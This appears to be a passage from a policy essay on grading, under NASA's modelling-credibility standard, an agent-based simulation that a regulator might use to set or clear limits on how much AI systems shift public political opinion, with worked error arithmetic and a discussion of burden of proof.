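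Developers need a limit on something they can measure before release, such as the shift in volunteers after one conversation. In the simulation, each point of that shift adds 0.15 points to the national shift (1.2 / 8), so a national shift of 2 points corresponds to a conversation effect of 2 / 0.15, or about 13.3 points. The regulator would make 13.3 the threshold for every system. No experiment has measured this relationship, so the simulation's influence on the decision is controlling. An error in the threshold would affect all developers and their users for years.

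**Clearing a system for release.** The developer can release the system without a longer study if the estimate is below 2 points. The conversation experiment supplies one input to the estimate, but nobody has measured a national shift for this system or a similar one, so the simulation's influence on the decision is again controlling.

### Rating harm to a society

The consequence column is the hardest to defend. NASA wrote its scale for injuries, equipment and missions. Its definition of human safety includes the public but concerns death, injury and occupational illness. An assessor who applies the scale literally could call a 2-point shift in opinion negligible, while another could call it catastrophic because it could decide a close referendum.

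NASA allows programmes to redefine the levels and even change their number. One row of its scale already grades equipment by how long a loss lasts and whether anyone can repair it, and a regulator could adapt that idea to public opinion:

| Level | NASA's scale for operational status | Possible equivalent for public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| I: Negligible | No effect | No measurable shift |
| II: Minor | At most a temporary effect | A shift that fades before any vote or law depends on it |
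| III: Moderate | Temporarily off-line for repair | A shift that lasts for months on an issue still open to debate |
| IV: Significant | Permanently degraded until repaired | A changed vote or law that a later vote can reverse |
| V: Catastrophic | Non-operational | A change that voters can no longer reverse, such as the end of free elections |

The same 2-point shift could belong in several of these rows, depending on how close the vote is. Suppose that without the AI system, support in a referendum is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. A 2-point shift changes the outcome only if support would have been between 48% and 50%, which happens in 10% of cases (2/20). A regulator who rates the worst plausible outcome will choose level IV, while one who rates the usual outcome will choose level III. NASA's consequence scale doesn't account for likelihood, so the regulator has to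 decide which outcome to rate and write down the reason.

Like NASA's top category, a scale based on reversibility ignores how many people a shift affects. Setting a minimum number of people for each level would help, but someone would still have to decide how many small changes are as bad as one large one, and there is no agreed answer.

The strongest objection is that a regulator who treats some shifts in opinion as harmful and others as harmless is judging political views, and a government could use this power to protect its own positions. The levels should therefore not depend on which side gains. The scale then has the same weakness as any numerical limit on influence, because it counts good persuasion, such as changing people's minds with accurate information about a vaccine, the same as manipulation.

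For the two most demanding uses, the choice among the upper consequence levels matters little at first, because a model with controlling influence is in a red cell whether the consequence is moderate, significant or catastrophic. Anyone who wants a lighter check for clearing a system would have to argue that a national shift of opinion is a minor consequence. The level matters more when the regulator adds other evidence to get out of the red cells. The simulation's influence has to fall only to significant if the consequence is moderate, but to minor if it is catastrophic, which requires at least limited data on the real system in real use.

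### Grades on the eleven factors

The table grades the simulation according to NASA's definitions, again on the assumption that reviewers accept the concept behind simulated people.

| Factor | Evidence in the hypothetical case | Level |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| Data pedigree | Documented survey data, but a language model with undisclosed training data | 0 |
| Verification | Tests of the network code, but no specification for the agents' answers | 1 |
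| Validation | Match with one conversation experiment, and no comparison with a national shift | 1 |
| Development technical review | Favourable formal review by the regulator's own statisticians | 2 |
| Development process and product management | Approved plan, controlled software versions, measured compliance | 3 |
| **Results** | | |
| Use assessment | First use, with rival campaigns and other AI systems left out | 1 for exploring and triggering, 0 for setting and clearing |
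| Input pedigree | Recent poll for starting opinions, developer's forecast for the number of users | 1 |
| Uncertainty characterisation | Four sources of error with numbers, combined in a simple formula | 2 |
| Results robustness | Effects of 6 out of 40 parameters measured, one at a time | 2 |
| Use and analysis technical review | None so far | 0 |
| Use process and product management | Approved procedure and archived runs | 2 |

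One of the two zeros that apply to every use is much easier to remove than the other. The regulator could remove the zero for the missing review within weeks by asking qualified people to examine the run. The team could remove the zero for data pedigree only by switching to a model with public training data, which may imitate people less well.

The team tuned the simulation on three conversation experiments and kept a fourth to check it, as NASA recommends. In the fourth, the simulated shift was 9.5 ± 2 points and the volunteers' shift was 7.5 ± 1. The ranges of 7.5 to 11.5 and 6.5 to 8.5 overlap, so the comparison passes NASA's minimum test. But it is a match under a single set of conditions, which NASA calls "point validation", and it concerns an input to the national estimate rather than the estimate itself. Validation therefore stays at level 1 for the regulator's question.

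For the use assessment to reach level 1, the simulation's omissions have to be acceptable for the proposed use. Leaving out rival campaigns is acceptable when staff are looking for ideas or deciding whether to order a study, but not for clearing a system, because a rival campaign could cancel the effect or make it larger.

NASA sets no minimum levels, so the ones below are proposals for this case. Bold type marks each minimum that the simulation misses.

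| Factor | Level reached | Exploring | Triggering | Setting | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 0 | 0 | 0 | **2** | **2** |
| Verification | 1 | 1 | 1 | **2** | **2** |
| Validation | 1 | 1 | **2** | **3** | **3** |
| Development technical review | 2 | 1 | 2 | **3** | **3** |
| Development process and product management | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Use assessment | 1 or 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** | **3** |
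| Input pedigree | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2** | **3** |
| Uncertainty characterisation | 2 | 1 | 2 | **3** | **3** |
| Results robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 | **4** | **3** |
| Use and analysis technical review | 0 | 0 | **2** | **3** | **3** |
| Use process and product management | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The simulation is already good enough for exploring. Before it is used to trigger tests, it needs a formal review of the run and a better comparison with data, such as predictions that the team publishes before an experiment lasting several weeks. The minimum for data pedigree can be zero for that use because volunteers will test every system the simulation flags, although systems it misses get no such check.

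The simulation misses nine of the eleven minimums for setting a threshold or clearing a system. The two uses need slightly different evidence. A threshold applies to systems that do not exist yet, so the regulator has to know how the result changes over a wide range of conditions, which is why the minimum for results robustness is 4. Clearing concerns a single system, so it needs better evidence about that system's details, such as how many people will use it.

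Level 3 for validation requires data on months of ordinary use. A regulator with such data would already know most of what it wanted the simulation to estimate, so the simulation would be useful mainly for the next AI system, if that system were similar enough to those already studied.

### The arithmetic of clearing a system

The estimate of 1.2 points is below the limit of 2, but the team also has to report how wrong it could be. It finds four sources of error, in percentage points of national support:

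- 0.2 from random differences between runs;
- 0.5 from the size of the conversation effect and how long it lasts;
- 0.9 from the number of people who will use the system;
- 1.1 from how strongly people influence their friends.

If these errors are independent, the team can combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root: √(0.04 + 0.25 + 0.81 + 1.21) = √2.31, or about 1.5. The estimate of 1.2 then has a range from −0.3 to 2.7. A negative figure means the system reduces support, for example because friends argue back. The range extends beyond 2, so the regulator cannot clear the system. At this estimate, the regulator could clear it only if the error were below 0.8.

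A second AI system is equally persuasive but comes preinstalled on phones, so its developer expects half of all adults to discuss politics with it. Its estimate is 6 points, five times the first system's. With the same error of 1.5, the range is 4.5 to 7.5, entirely above the limit. An error of 1.5 allows the regulator to clear systems with estimates below 0.5 and to conclude that those with estimates above 3.5 exceed the limit. For estimates between 0.5 and 3.5, the simulation does not show whether a system exceeds the limit.

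The error has an even larger effect on the threshold. A conversation effect of 13.3 points corresponds to a national shift of 2 points only if the simulation is exactly right. If its national estimates could be 1.5 points too low or too high, the true shift could be 2 points when the simulated shift is anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Dividing those limits by 0.15 gives conversation effects from about 3.3 to 23.3 points. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers moved people by about 7 points and AI systems by about 13. Both effects fall within that range, so the regulator could not tell whether the threshold should cover a system as persuasive as a professional canvasser.

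The team calculated the error behind all these ranges by varying the simulation's inputs. To rely on it, the regulator needs a comparison with real outcomes under conditions like those of the intended use, and no such comparison exists yet. If real people influenced their friends three times as strongly as the agents do, the first system's effect would be 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 2 points, exactly at the limit. A rival campaign, which the simulation omits, could move the result further in either direction.

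The estimate of 6 is far above the limit, but it is a bigger extrapolation. The error probably grows with the number of users. If it grows in proportion, it is 7.5 points, and the resulting range of −1.5 to 13.5 is of no use to the regulator. Most people may use the preinstalled system for recipes and train times. If only a quarter as many discuss politics with it as the developer expects, the effect falls to 1.5 points, below the limit. The regulator can conclude that the second system exceeds the limit only if it knows that the error for systems of this kind is less than 4 points.

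### Wrongly clearing and wrongly restricting

The first system falls in the undecided zone, so the regulator needs a rule for who has the burden of proof. If developers have to show that the system is below the limit, the regulator restricts it, but if the regulator has to show that it is above the limit, it goes on sale.

One view is that clearing a system needs stronger evidence. A harmful system may reach millions of people before anyone notices, and the developer has the usage data that could reveal the harm. False reassurance is also a danger, because a regulator has less reason to study a system it has cleared, just as people rarely look for the fault in a bad model that matches bad data.

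The opposite view is that restrictions also do harm, and that the people harmed are hard to identify. Users lose a system that might have helped them correct a false belief, and nobody counts those losses. Restricting what a system may say about politics affects what people can read and discuss, and many legal systems require the state to justify such limits. A restricted system produces no data, so the regulator may never learn that it was harmless.

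Suppose errors follow a normal distribution and the true value falls within 1.5 points of the estimate 95% of the time. The chance that the first system exceeds 2 points is then about 15%, so the regulator should restrict it only if wrongly clearing it is more than about 5.7 times as bad as wrongly restricting it (0.85 / 0.15). People who disagree about the decision may therefore agree about the evidence and differ only on that ratio.

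The ratio should depend on how easily the regulator can reverse the decision. A company that runs a system on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, although it cannot undo changes in opinion that have already happened. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and no regulator can recall them. Equal evidence may be reasonable for the system on the company's servers if somebody is monitoring its effects, but publishing the weights should require much stronger evidence. A restriction should also have an end date, so the developer has a reason to collect better data and the regulator has to look at them.

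### Four remedies

The regulator could run a field study that gives people in randomly chosen towns early access to the system and compares their opinions with those in other towns after six months. If it randomized individuals instead, users would influence friends in the comparison group. To measure a difference in support with a margin of error of 0.8 points, the regulator needs about 30,000 people in each group, if their answers are independent and support is near 50%. But people in the same town tend to give similar answers. With 300 people from each town and a correlation of only 0.01 between their answers, the study needs about four times as many people, or 120,000 per group. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce the number considerably.

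Smaller studies could improve the simulation instead. More runs would hardly help, because reducing the random error from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the total at about 1.5. Even a perfect measurement of how people influence their friends would reduce the total only to about 1.05. If the team used friendship surveys and usage records from similar systems to lower both large errors to 0.4, the total would be √(0.04 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.16), or about 0.78. That would be just enough to clear the first system if the estimate stays at 1.2, but better data would probably change the estimate too.

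The regulator can reduce the model's influence by keeping the simulation as it is and adding other evidence. NASA notes that projects commonly use several models for a critical decision and compare their results. A second simulation built on the same language model would probably share the first one's faults, so an independent model with written rules would be a better check. Even a credible second model only lowers the influence from controlling to significant, and with a significant consequence the cell stays red. To reach yellow, the regulator also needs ample data from similar systems in similar conditions, such as the results of earlier field studies.

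When a proposed use exceeds what a model can do, NASA lets the project either narrow the use or proceed at risk. The regulator could stop using the simulation to clear systems and use it only to trigger tests. It should then order a study whenever the upper end of the range is above 2 points, which happens for any estimate above 0.5. The first system would get a longer study, and the regulator would not clear or restrict any system based on the simulation alone. If many systems have estimates above 0.5, the studies will be expensive, and the regulator will have a good reason to reduce the error.

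If the regulator decides to proceed at risk, NASA requires a warning on the results. For the first system, it might read: "We used this simulation outside its domain of validation. The data cover single conversations, but the estimate covers six months of use and contact between friends. The true effect could exceed the limit, and we do not know how likely this is." A minister who reads this warning before the estimate of 1.2 is less likely to treat the system as safe.

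Without the simulation, the regulator could multiply reach by effect, which gives 0.8 points and which anyone can check. The simulation adds 0.4 points for influence between friends, which is its least tested part. Until somebody measures that influence, the simple calculation may be the more defensible basis for a decision, with a margin for what it leaves out. The uncertainty would remain, though, because experts would have to guess the effect of friends, and their guesses might be worse than the simulation's estimate.

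### Discipline or borrowed authority

The grades might make the regulator more careful, or they might make a weak simulation look official. The argument for grading is that the team has to write down what it has not done. In a press release, the team could truthfully say that the simulation uses 10,000 agents, matches an experiment and passed a formal review. The table also shows readers that nobody has compared the simulation with a national shift of opinion. NASA requires reports to show every shortfall, so a team cannot mention only its strengths.

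NASA's evidence for its modelling worksheet and standard is fairly weak support for grading social simulations. NASA defends the worksheet by citing a study in which surgical checklists were associated with fewer deaths and complications. But a surgical checklist prevents people from forgetting steps they know how to do, and nobody knows how to validate a predicted national shift in opinion before it happens. Before writing the first version of the handbook, NASA also tried its standard on four projects, including models of the Orion capsule's water landing and a Mars lander's descent. The general findings favoured a structured process, consistent terms and accuracy requirements suited to critical analyses, but they do not show that better-graded models made better predictions.

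The case against grading is that a table of numbers can impress people who don't read it closely. A minister might tell parliament that officials had assessed the simulation "under NASA's standard", which would be true but would suggest far more than the grades justify. The team could also improve its grades without learning anything about public opinion. If it raised both review factors to level 3, both management factors to 4, uncertainty characterisation to 3 and results robustness to 4, the eleven grades would add up to 25 instead of 15, while validation stayed at 1. NASA advises against adding grades together, but a journalist or a lobbyist could still do it.

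A regulator can make this harder. NASA does not require numerical labels, so the report could use phrases such as "no supporting information", which nobody can add up. NASA also recommends that reports include dissenting technical opinions and state whether the results are credible enough for the actual use. Its outline for a user's guide has an entry for what a model should not be used for, where the team could write that the simulation should not be used to clear an AI system.

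The effect of grading also depends on what would happen without it. If the regulator would use the simulation anyway, the grades can only make its weaknesses more visible. If officials would have rejected an unassessed simulation, a formal assessment could persuade them to accept a poor one. The best protection is a minimum validation grade that the regulator publishes before the team starts work and cannot waive for the two red uses. If officials can lower the minimum after they see the grade, the assessment does little to protect the public and gives the regulator an official-looking document to cite in court.
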